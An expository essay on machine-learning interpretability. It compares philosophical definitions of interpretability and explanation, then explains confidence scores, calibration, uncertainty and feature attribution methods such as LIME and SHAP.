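- *Simulatability*: a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
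- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

A model can have one of these without the others. We understand well how linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are trained, but nobody could work through one with a very large number of features. Even a single weight can mislead, since the one linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

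The other sense is post-hoc interpretability, which covers anything else people can learn from a trained model. A program might generate a sentence defending a diagnosis, or show the doctor similar tumours from earlier cases. Either may be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this second sense, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. Admissions officers, for example, have cited an applicant's "leadership" to explain decisions that were in fact discriminatory. Lipton warns designers that an algorithm tuned to please its audience could learn to produce similarly misleading explanations. He advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

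Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants to reserve the word "interpretable" for models that people can understand because of how they are built. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know. They might limit it to a handful of features, or require the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. Which constraint helps depends on the field, so Rudin doesn't offer a single definition.

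She argues against explaining black boxes partly because the explanations "must be wrong". By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it would equal the original and nobody would need the original, so it must differ somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

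Even an imitation that agreed with the original model would not necessarily explain it. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the available data. An imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would misrepresent how the model made each one. Rudin thinks reporters at ProPublica wrongly treated such an imitation as an explanation of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Their approximation depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too.

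The argument is sound for imitations but does not cover everything people call an explanation. "Because it has eight legs, and beetles have six" is true but leaves out nearly all of what Miller's arthropod program does. Rudin's main proposal does not depend on this point, though. She reports that a model with three rules, about age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features. For photographs, she grants that deep networks brought large gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, so her remedy is least developed for cases like the dog.

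### Explanations that nobody can take in

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem. In *What is Interpretability?*, they argue that neural networks have always been explainable. They start from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and some facts. For example, we can deduce that a steel bearing rolled across the table from the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody brought a magnet close. In the second, the facts only have to make the event probable. In the other two, explaining an event means identifying the causal processes that led to it, or the parts and activities of the mechanism that produced it.

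An explanation of any of these kinds is still an explanation if it becomes more complex. If someone replaces one law with ten that jointly imply it, the deduction is longer but still valid, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility of explanation. They apply it to a hospital system that sorts mammograms by breast density, built on the 18-layer version of ResNet, the kind of network that scored the Samoyed. To explain one classification by deduction, a researcher would list every weight in the network, every pixel value in the image, and the rule that assigns the image to the most probable class, which together imply the output. Hardly anyone could understand the list, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it would still explain the classification.

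Interpretation, then, means turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues sort the ways of doing this into three pairs.

An interpretation can be partial or total. A partial interpretation explains the same thing but changes the grounds or the reasoning, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation. For example, if an explanation says that a variable *v* matters to the classification, and someone finds out that *v* is the amount of radiologically white tissue, every part of the new explanation is about white tissue.

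An interpretation can be global or local. A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original explained. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, $h(x) = |x|$, then $f(x) = x$ is a simpler function that fully explains its behavior on positive inputs.

*Approximative or isomorphic.* An approximation replaces the network *f* with a more understandable function *g* whose outputs are close to it, for instance in the sense that

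$$\int (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$$

is small. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure of the original and presents it in a more familiar form. In practice the two can run together. Researchers can train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to copy a network, but the closer the copy, the larger the tree tends to be, until nobody understands it either.

These approximations are what Rudin refuses to call explanations. For Erasmus and colleagues they are the normal means of helping people understand.

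Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already were. They are also usually trying to understand the model itself, rather than simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two terms as equivalent and define both through understanding. They are right about how researchers talk. But as Erasmus and colleagues point out, the full record of a calculation can be available and correct and still help nobody, whichever terms we use.

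### Doing without the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that anyone needs the concept of interpretability. She argues that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property amounts to it. People also tend to want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve those goals. A bank could look for discrimination by comparing results across groups of applicants, without examining how the model works.

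Krishnan adds that the causes of an output are not reasons for it. In a passage quoted in Andrea Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan compares giving a causal account of a network to a person answering a question about their reasons by describing "how their neurons are firing". She does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

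Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money, even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. A case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues supports their reply. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered patients with asthma. Krishnan's approach works when people know which harm to test for, but someone who can read the model may find a harm nobody had thought of.

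### The 80% score under each definition

Whether Dobson's narrow claim about confidence scores holds depends on what a model would need in order to count as interpretable.

| Definition | What is needed | Does "80% dog" provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dobson, *Interpretable Outputs* | Evidence from which readers can argue about what is ambiguous | No: one number is too little to argue from |
| Lipton, transparency | A grasp of the whole model, its parts or its training | No: the number appears after the calculation is over |
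| Lipton, post-hoc | Further useful information, for a stated purpose | Possibly, if the purpose is to pick out doubtful cases |
| Rudin | A form that people can follow | No: a rule list and a black box can both print it |
| Erasmus and colleagues | A way to make an explanation easier to understand | No: the score does not explain how the model reached it |
| Krishnan, *Against Interpretability* | Nothing, since the term is too vague to test | The question should be about the purpose instead |

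The narrow claim that a confidence score does not make a model interpretable holds in most rows of the table, but it depends on ambiguity only in the first. In the other rows where it holds, the reason is that the score does not show how the model works. The same reason applies under Miller's definition, which is an observer's understanding of what caused the decision. Readers can therefore accept the narrow claim without holding any view about hermeneutics.

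A confidence score comes closest to counting as interpretation in Lipton's post-hoc sense. He asks for a clear objective and evidence that the method meets it. A well-calibrated score could meet the objective of helping a doctor decide which scans to check again, although one could object that the score is part of the prediction rather than something added to it.

Erasmus and colleagues accept a statistical account of explanation, on which facts that make something probable can explain it. A confidence score could also count as an explanation on this account. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, a report of 80% for "dog" makes it probable that the picture shows a dog. But a falling barometer also makes a storm probable, and nobody thinks it explains the storm. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that critics attribute such problems to the account's neglect of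 causes.

### Whether a model can contain meanings

All of this assumes that a model contains something to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, gives a reason for caution. The researchers gave BERT, a Transformer for processing text, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded its internal numbers. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input, to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. The probe reached what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy on sentences it had not been trained on.

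An untrained network has learned nothing about films. The probe probably succeeds because random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them. It learned the link to praise or blame from labels that people had supplied. A researcher who ran the same probe on a trained network and announced that it "contains sentiment" could be crediting the network with something the probe had learned from the labels.

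This fits Gadamer's view that meaning arises when a reader meets a work. Ricoeur's idea of a text, which *Ricoeur and the Concept of Text* describes as written discourse left to a reader to interpret, also fits that view. The Samoyed network is another example, because its output is 1,000 numbers in a fixed order and the word "Samoyed" comes from a separate list of names that people wrote.

The best reply is to look at trained networks instead of untrained ones, because training changes the weights until some patterns respond reliably to certain things in the pictures and affect the output. If a pattern responds to muzzles, and removing it lowers the score for every dog, then it affects the output whether or not anyone interprets it. That seems enough to say that the pattern carries information about muzzles. It may not be enough to say that the pattern has meaning in Gadamer's sense, which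 also requires somebody to whom the muzzle matters. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "meaning" and partly about whether each pattern responds to one kind of thing or several, which is a factual question that experiments can test.

### Which comes first

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something done to an explanation, so it requires an explanation to begin with. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), writing from the engineering side in *XAI Handbook*, similarly define an explanation as a description of facts that helps people understand them, and interpretation as assigning meaning to an explanation. For example, a heatmap describes how strongly the output depends on each pixel. Someone then has to interpret it by saying that red stands for high values, and that red on a chicken's beak is evidence that the model has detected the beak.

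In Dobson's example of the sum, however, the researcher can ask whether the model has learned addition before anyone has explained how it produced its list of answers. People also interpret poems without knowing how the poet wrote them. So interpretation can begin without an explanation, but at that stage the interpreter has no way to rule out competing interpretations. Both "it has learned addition" and "it has learned which numbers tend to follow a plus sign" fit the list, and an account of how the model computed its answers could eliminate one of them.

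Explanation may depend on interpretation in turn. In the mammogram example, somebody looks up what *v* stands for, but nobody has written down what a pattern inside a trained network stands for. Someone has to decide that the pattern stands for muzzles before a researcher can offer "the muzzle raised the score" as an explanation. If a later test shows that the pattern also responds to teapots, the researcher has to revise the description of the part and then the account of the whole. The hermeneutic circle describes this work rather well, without implying that the network itself interprets.

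### A different kind of task, or a different question

A simpler view might be that interpreters and explainers ask different questions about the same thing. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts kinds of interpretability by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it. One person wants to use the trained model to explain a single output, while another wants to use the model and its training procedure to explain the model's general behaviour. On this scheme, "What does this pattern mean?" could become a request to explain the pattern using the data, and interpretation would not need its own category.

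Someone who thinks interpretation in the humanities differs in kind from interpretation in machine learning can point to how people judge the answers. Kommers and colleagues insist that several interpretations of a cultural work can be valid at once and need not be reduced to one. Explanations also vary with the person asking, as Miller shows with his account of foils. But once someone asks "why a spider and not a beetle?", the number of legs either made the difference or didn't, whereas the same question about what a novel means can have several good answers.

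Neither description fits everything that Dobson counts as ambiguity. A researcher could test whether the network has learned the breed or the fur, though this looks like a matter of interpretation, by recolouring a Samoyed brown in the photographs and checking the score. If the score collapsed, that would be evidence against the breed reading, and how plausible the reading seemed would matter little. That part of the ambiguity was a gap in the explanation, as the sceptic supposed.

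People who agreed on every fact about the network could still disagree about whether "Samoyed" and "white wolf" were sensible categories, and about what choosing them shows about ImageNet's makers. No photograph could settle either question. The sceptic's last reply is that these questions are about the people who built the collection, not about the network. If so, Dobson's broad claim holds for the labels the model outputs but not for the computation that produces them.

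## What a confidence score measures and what it leaves out

The 80% in Dobson's example comes from the last step of a classifier's calculation. By then the network has reduced the photograph to a few numbers, and one line of arithmetic turns them into percentages.

### How raw outputs become percentages

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw output for each category, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output, which makes them all positive, and then divides each result by the total:

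$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw output for category *k* and $p_k$ is its probability. Suppose a network with three categories produces 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and −0.7 for "fox":

| Category | Raw output *z* | $e^z$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 80% |
| Wolf | 0.3 | 1.35 | 15% |
| Fox | −0.7 | 0.50 | 5% |

The confidence score is the largest share, 80%.

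Adding the same number to all three raw outputs leaves the percentages unchanged, because it multiplies every entry in the third column by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Raw outputs of 12.0, 10.3 and 9.3 also give 80%, 15% and 5%, and so do −8.0, −9.7 and −10.7. The score therefore depends only on how far "dog" is ahead of the other categories. Given a photograph of a teapot, this network would still divide 100% among dog, wolf and fox.

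### Being right 80% of the time

Softmax makes the numbers add up to 100%, but it doesn't ensure that a model is right 80% of the time when it prints 80%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

at every level of confidence *p*, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted category, *Y* the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Out of 100 predictions at 80%, 80 should be right.

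The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

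Here *n* is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in band *m*, and acc and conf are that band's share of right answers and average confidence. An invented model with 100 predictions might look like this:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 (60%) | 0 | 0 |

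The ECE is 0.055, so on average the model's confidence is off by 5.5 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often overconfident. On a collection of small photographs, an old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This seems to happen partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the measured error by making the network more confident.

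The proposed remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by one number, which engineers choose using pictures they kept out of training. Dividing the raw outputs in the dog example by 2 would lower the score from 80% to 59%. The label would still be "dog", and the network's weights would not change.

Other corrections also work without looking inside the model. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, trained a network to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans, then used a simple rule to correct each of its scores. The ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.006, while accuracy stayed at about 81%. The corrected scores were much more reliable, but producing them didn't require anyone to learn how the network worked.

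A model can be perfectly calibrated without using its input. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a collection show dogs, and a program prints "dog, 80%" for every picture. All its predictions fall into one band, where the average confidence and the share of correct answers are both 80%, so its ECE is zero. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, warns that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

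For this reason, researchers often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the dog program it is 0.5, no better than chance.

### Two loan models with the same scores

The strongest argument for Dobson's narrow claim, that a confidence score does not make a model interpretable, comes from how softmax works. Softmax computes the score from the raw outputs alone, so two models that produce the same raw outputs for an input also produce the same score. But they can arrive at those outputs in different ways, much as one person works out 6 × 15 by adding 60 and 30 while another looks it up in a table, so nobody can tell from the score how a model arrived at it. Good calibration doesn't help, because it depends only on the predictions, their scores and the right answers, which can all be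 the same for both models.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers. All 600 with high incomes live in the north of the city, and 480 of them repaid. All 400 with low incomes live in the south, and 120 of them repaid. The bank tries two models, one of which uses only income and the other only the postcode. They give these chances of repayment:

| Applicant | Income model | Postcode model |
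|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 80% | 80% |
| Low income, south | 30% | 30% |
| High income, south | 80% | 30% |
| Low income, north | 30% | 80% |

Every past borrower falls in one of the first two rows, so the models agree on the bank's records and both are perfectly calibrated. They differ only for high-income applicants from the south and low-income applicants from the north. A low-income applicant from the south gets 30% from both models and can't tell from that number whether a higher income or a change of address would improve it.

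The bank could test whether the score depends on postcode by changing the postcode on an application and checking whether the score changes. This is a good test, and many explanation methods rely on something similar. But the evidence comes from comparing scores for inputs chosen for the test, and the bank could not have got it from one score, or even from all 1,000 in its records.

If two models agreed on every possible input, the difference between them probably wouldn't matter to any applicant, though it might matter to an engineer who wanted to repair one of them. But nobody can check every possible input to an image classifier. People know only that two models agree on the pictures they have tried, so they are in the same position as the bank with its 1,000 records.

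### What a low score can mean

A score of 60% for "dog" can have different causes. The photograph may be too blurred for anyone to be sure. It may be sharp but show a rare breed that was missing from the training pictures. Or it may show a cross between a dog and a wolf, which fits both categories about equally well. A better camera would help with the blurred photograph, and more training pictures would help with the rare breed. For the cross, people have to decide what the categories mean.

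Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both, describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness in the data, such as wrong labels or overlap between categories. Even someone who knew everything about how the data arose would still face it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and it should shrink as a model learns from more data.

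This division puts the blurred photograph and the cross in the same category, although only the photograph has a hidden right answer. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different concepts.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is clear only within a particular model of the situation. Its example is a coin toss, which normally counts as random, although someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance.

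Uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from missing knowledge are also hard to separate in measurements. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes experiments in which measures of randomness detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as measures designed for that purpose. The measures of missing knowledge predicted disagreement between human labellers just as well as the measures of randomness did. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty "cannot be split exactly".

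Even a rough split between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs can be useful, however. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested one on photographs of faces, where people often disagree about the emotion. With a single uncertainty score, any cutoff put ambiguous faces and unfamiliar pictures on the same side. Two scores separated them, though not cleanly, since both rose with disagreement among labellers (correlations of 0.66 and 0.59). If separating them takes at least two scores, a single confidence score of 60% can't show whether a picture is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

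Earlier studies had found that image classifiers became less accurate and less well calibrated as pictures became less like the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on less familiar material, such as blurred photographs and drawings of the same objects. Calibration still got worse on the unfamiliar pictures, but more slowly for the newest designs, and larger models were better calibrated on them than smaller ones. The newest designs were also among the best calibrated on ordinary photographs, so the overconfidence found in 2017 is not inherent to accurate networks. All the pictures showed objects from the classifiers' own list, so the results do not cover cases such as a dog classifier given a picture of a teapot.

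One of their comparisons illustrates how little calibration reveals about what a model has learned. They trained the same design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures. More pictures made the models more accurate, but after temperature scaling, the ECE of one version was between 0.018 and 0.019 every time.

### When people disagree about the label

Asking many people to label the same input can reveal whether it has several legitimate readings. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 labels for 10,000 small photographs, about 51 for each. Standard classifiers, which learn from one label per photograph, did not distribute their probabilities across the categories the way people's labels were distributed. Networks that learned from all the labels came closer, and were much less confident when they were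 wrong.

But these photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. Much of the disagreement probably comes from blur rather than from animals that fit two categories.

Blur can't explain why people disagree about sentences. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences for which people judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" and "A musician is performing", some readers would say that the second follows, while others would object that the man may only be tuning the guitar. Each pair had 100 votes and was chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about it.

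Baan and colleagues calculated the ECE of an ideal classifier that reproduces people's votes exactly. When 60 of 100 people choose "follows", this classifier gives that answer a probability of 60%. Standard practice treats the majority's choice as the right answer, so the classifier is always right and its confidence looks much too low, giving it an ECE of 0.25. The language model RoBERTa scored 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the ideal classifier. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

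So "80%" can mean either the chance that the label matches the majority's choice or the share of people who would choose it. The difference hardly matters for an obvious dog, but where people are divided, one score can't be right in both senses. Someone who sees only the number doesn't know which meaning the designers intended, so the score needs interpretation in Dobson's sense before anyone can use it.

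A measure that takes in the whole list of probabilities avoids some of this. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares classifiers with labellers using entropy, which measures how widely votes or probabilities are spread over *K* categories:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are evenly divided. The dog, wolf and fox scores of 80%, 15% and 5% give 0.56. Swapping the wolf and fox scores would give the same value, so a model could match people's uncertainty exactly and still differ from them about what else the picture might show.

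Disagreement among labellers does not prove that the input is ambiguous. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the cause is often real ambiguity in the concept rather than a mistake. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai et al., 2026) points out that bias, noise, misunderstandings and poor definitions can also divide labellers. Finding the cause requires looking at the item and considering the labellers' reasons. Neither the votes nor a score that matches them records those reasons.

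### Confidence in language models

A language model applies softmax to the possible next words or parts of words, so it calculates the probability of a particular wording rather than of the answer that the wording expresses. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, the model would name Paris 90% of the time, but its most likely wording would have a probability of only 50%.

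Researchers measured confidence in the answer rather than its wording by having each model answer every question 50 times. They grouped answers that meant the same thing and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. They ran over 650 such tests on trivia and mathematics questions. Models that had only learned to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

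Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that training removes most gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy because they are easy to correct. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, slightly lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions would improve its predictions of text, which training rewards. The theory applies only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a particular answer.

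The theory does not cover models that companies train further with rewards to make them follow instructions, and many of these were overconfident. Writing out the reasoning first also made calibration worse on mathematics, sometimes by making models underconfident. Models without the further training were underconfident on school-level problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it only modestly more often than other answers.

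Before a score of this kind can be calculated, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and the researchers often left that to another language model. It is easy to group "Paris" with "It's Paris", but people could disagree about whether two summaries of a novel say the same thing. The score depends on this interpretation and so can't replace it, even though it may look like a measure of meaning, which is what Dobson found missing.

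Companies often don't give users access to a model's probabilities, but anyone can ask the model how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConfidenceBench* with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were calculations or puzzles about objects. Others were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

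The study used the Brier score. Someone who guesses among four answers and always reports 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367.

Some newer models are well calibrated on routine work. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), language models labeled texts and stated their confidence. Across 15 tasks, the median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5.

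Calibration on harder work can be far worse. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It solved nine of the 87 problems that proved suitable for the test, or 10.3%, while its average stated chance was 61.7%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. The selection probably explains some of this overconfidence, since a list of problems that a model considers promising is likely to include many that it overrates.

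Even so, the scores partly predicted which problems the model would solve. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it had scored below 60%, and 3 of the 8 it had scored between 80% and 89%. The scores had an AUROC of 0.714, so a mathematician could have used them to decide which problems to try first. But Khaitan and colleagues had to read the model's attempts to find out why some failed. The problem with the highest score, 90%, stayed open because the model had reduced it to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

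### Whether confidence explains a prediction

Some philosophers count confidence as a kind of explanation. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, argue that software that advises people should give them reasons, counterfactuals (what would have changed the prediction) and confidence. They write that a model's confidence partly explains its prediction, which it made "because it was confident". They compare this to a doctor who explains a choice of treatment by saying they were confident in the diagnosis, given the patient's symptoms and test results.

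The comparison with a doctor works for explaining actions. A less confident doctor might have ordered another test, so the doctor's confidence affected the treatment. Similarly, if a bank's software approves every loan with a score above 75%, a score of 80% explains an approval. But the symptoms and test results, not the doctor's confidence, explain the diagnosis, and Dorsch and Moll had to include them to make the doctor's answer sound natural.

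Dorsch and Moll reasonably treat an expert's confidence as a reason to believe what the expert says. In their example, a hiker at a crossroads wants to know how sure a companion is about the route. But the hiker also wants to know the companion's reasons, which Dorsch and Moll list separately. A reason to believe a prediction does not explain how the model arrived at it. They accept this later, writing that confidence and similar information "do not reveal how the model yielded its prediction".

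The best support for their view may come from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who in the 1960s described a type of explanation that he called inductive-statistical. His example is a patient named Jones, who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. The explanation has two premises. One is a statistical law: people with such an infection who take penicillin very probably recover. The other is a set of facts: Jones had the infection and took penicillin. Together they make it very probable that Jones would recover. In symbols,

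$$\begin{array}{l} P(G \mid F) = r \\ F(a) \\ \hline\hline G(a) \end{array} \quad [r]$$

where *a* is Jones, *F* is having the infection and taking penicillin, and *G* is recovering. The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the *r* in brackets is how strongly they support it.

A confidence score alone gives the bracketed number in Hempel's schema for explanations, without the premises. A doctor who replied only "95%" when asked why Jones recovered would not have explained anything. Turning "80% dog" into such an explanation would require a law about pictures with certain features and the fact that this picture has them.

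Calibration can supply the kind of premise Hempel's account of statistical explanation needs, since a well-calibrated score of 80% for "dog" makes it probable that the label is correct. But Hempel also required the statistical law to reflect everything known to be relevant to the case. If Jones's infection is known to resist penicillin, for example, the general recovery rate for patients given penicillin no longer explains his recovery.

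A calibrated confidence score can still be too high or too low for some kinds of input. Suppose a model gives each of 100 pictures a score of 80%. Sixty were taken on grass, and the model is right about 54 of them. The other 40 were taken on snow, and it is right about 26. It is right about 80 of the 100 overall, so it is perfectly calibrated at this level. But it is right about only 65% of the pictures taken on snow, and someone who sees only the score can't tell.

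Even if the model met the requirement, the argument would only give grounds for expecting the picture to show a dog, when the question was why the model printed "dog". An ordinary image classifier involves no chance when it picks the label, so the label follows with certainty whether the score is 80% or 35%, as in the deduction that Erasmus and colleagues describe. The score therefore does not measure the strength of any explanation of what the model did.

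This affects how to read Dobson's sentence, which presents the 80% as something that "an explainable model might produce". If Dobson means only that such models often come with scores, the remark is harmless, but if he means that the score helps make the model explainable, he concedes too much. Guo and colleagues also link confidence to interpretability, calling calibrated confidence important for it mainly because it helps users decide when to trust a network.

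The 80% score is also a poor example for his broad claim that a good explanation still leaves interpretation undone, because someone who has only the score has neither an explanation nor an interpretation. A better test of the claim would start with an attempt to explain the output, such as a list of the features that raised or lowered the score.

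## What feature attributions can and cannot explain

Feature attributions can reveal differences between models that confidence scores don't. Suppose a bank has two models, one that relies on income and one that relies on postcode, and both give every past borrower the same scores. An attribution that credited the first model's output to income and the second's to postcode would reveal the difference. Whether an attribution method does this reliably depends on how it calculates each feature's contribution.

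### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest method measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write this as

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where *S* is the score for a category and *x* is the input. Software finds these gradients by working backwards through the network's layers. For a photograph in TensorFlow's flower tutorial it would produce 97,200 numbers, one for each colour value. A picture that shows the size of these numbers as brightness is called a saliency map.

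Gradients describe only tiny changes. If a network is already so sure of "dog" that darkening a pixel makes no difference, that pixel's gradient is close to zero, even if painting over the whole head would change the label. Integrated Gradients tries to correct this. It starts from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, moves towards the photograph in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

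$$E_j(x) = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

LIME, a method from 2016, needs no access to the network's weights. For a photograph, the program divides the picture into patches and makes many copies in which some patches take on the average colour of their surroundings. It runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a simple formula to the results,

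$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if patch *i* is present and 0 if it is not. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and a penalty keeps the formula short. Each $\phi_i$ is the attribution for one patch. The formula only imitates the classifier near one photograph, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies to it.

The third method borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. The program adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible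 order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before feature *i*. With 20 features there are over a million sets to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

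Lundberg and Lee show that, among attributions with LIME's additive form, only this one has three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and the starting value $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

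We can determine which attribution is correct only after we decide what the model outputs when features are missing. Lundberg and Lee define this output, *v*(*S*), as the model's average output over inputs that share the known feature values. To reduce computation, many programs fill in the missing values as if the features were independent.

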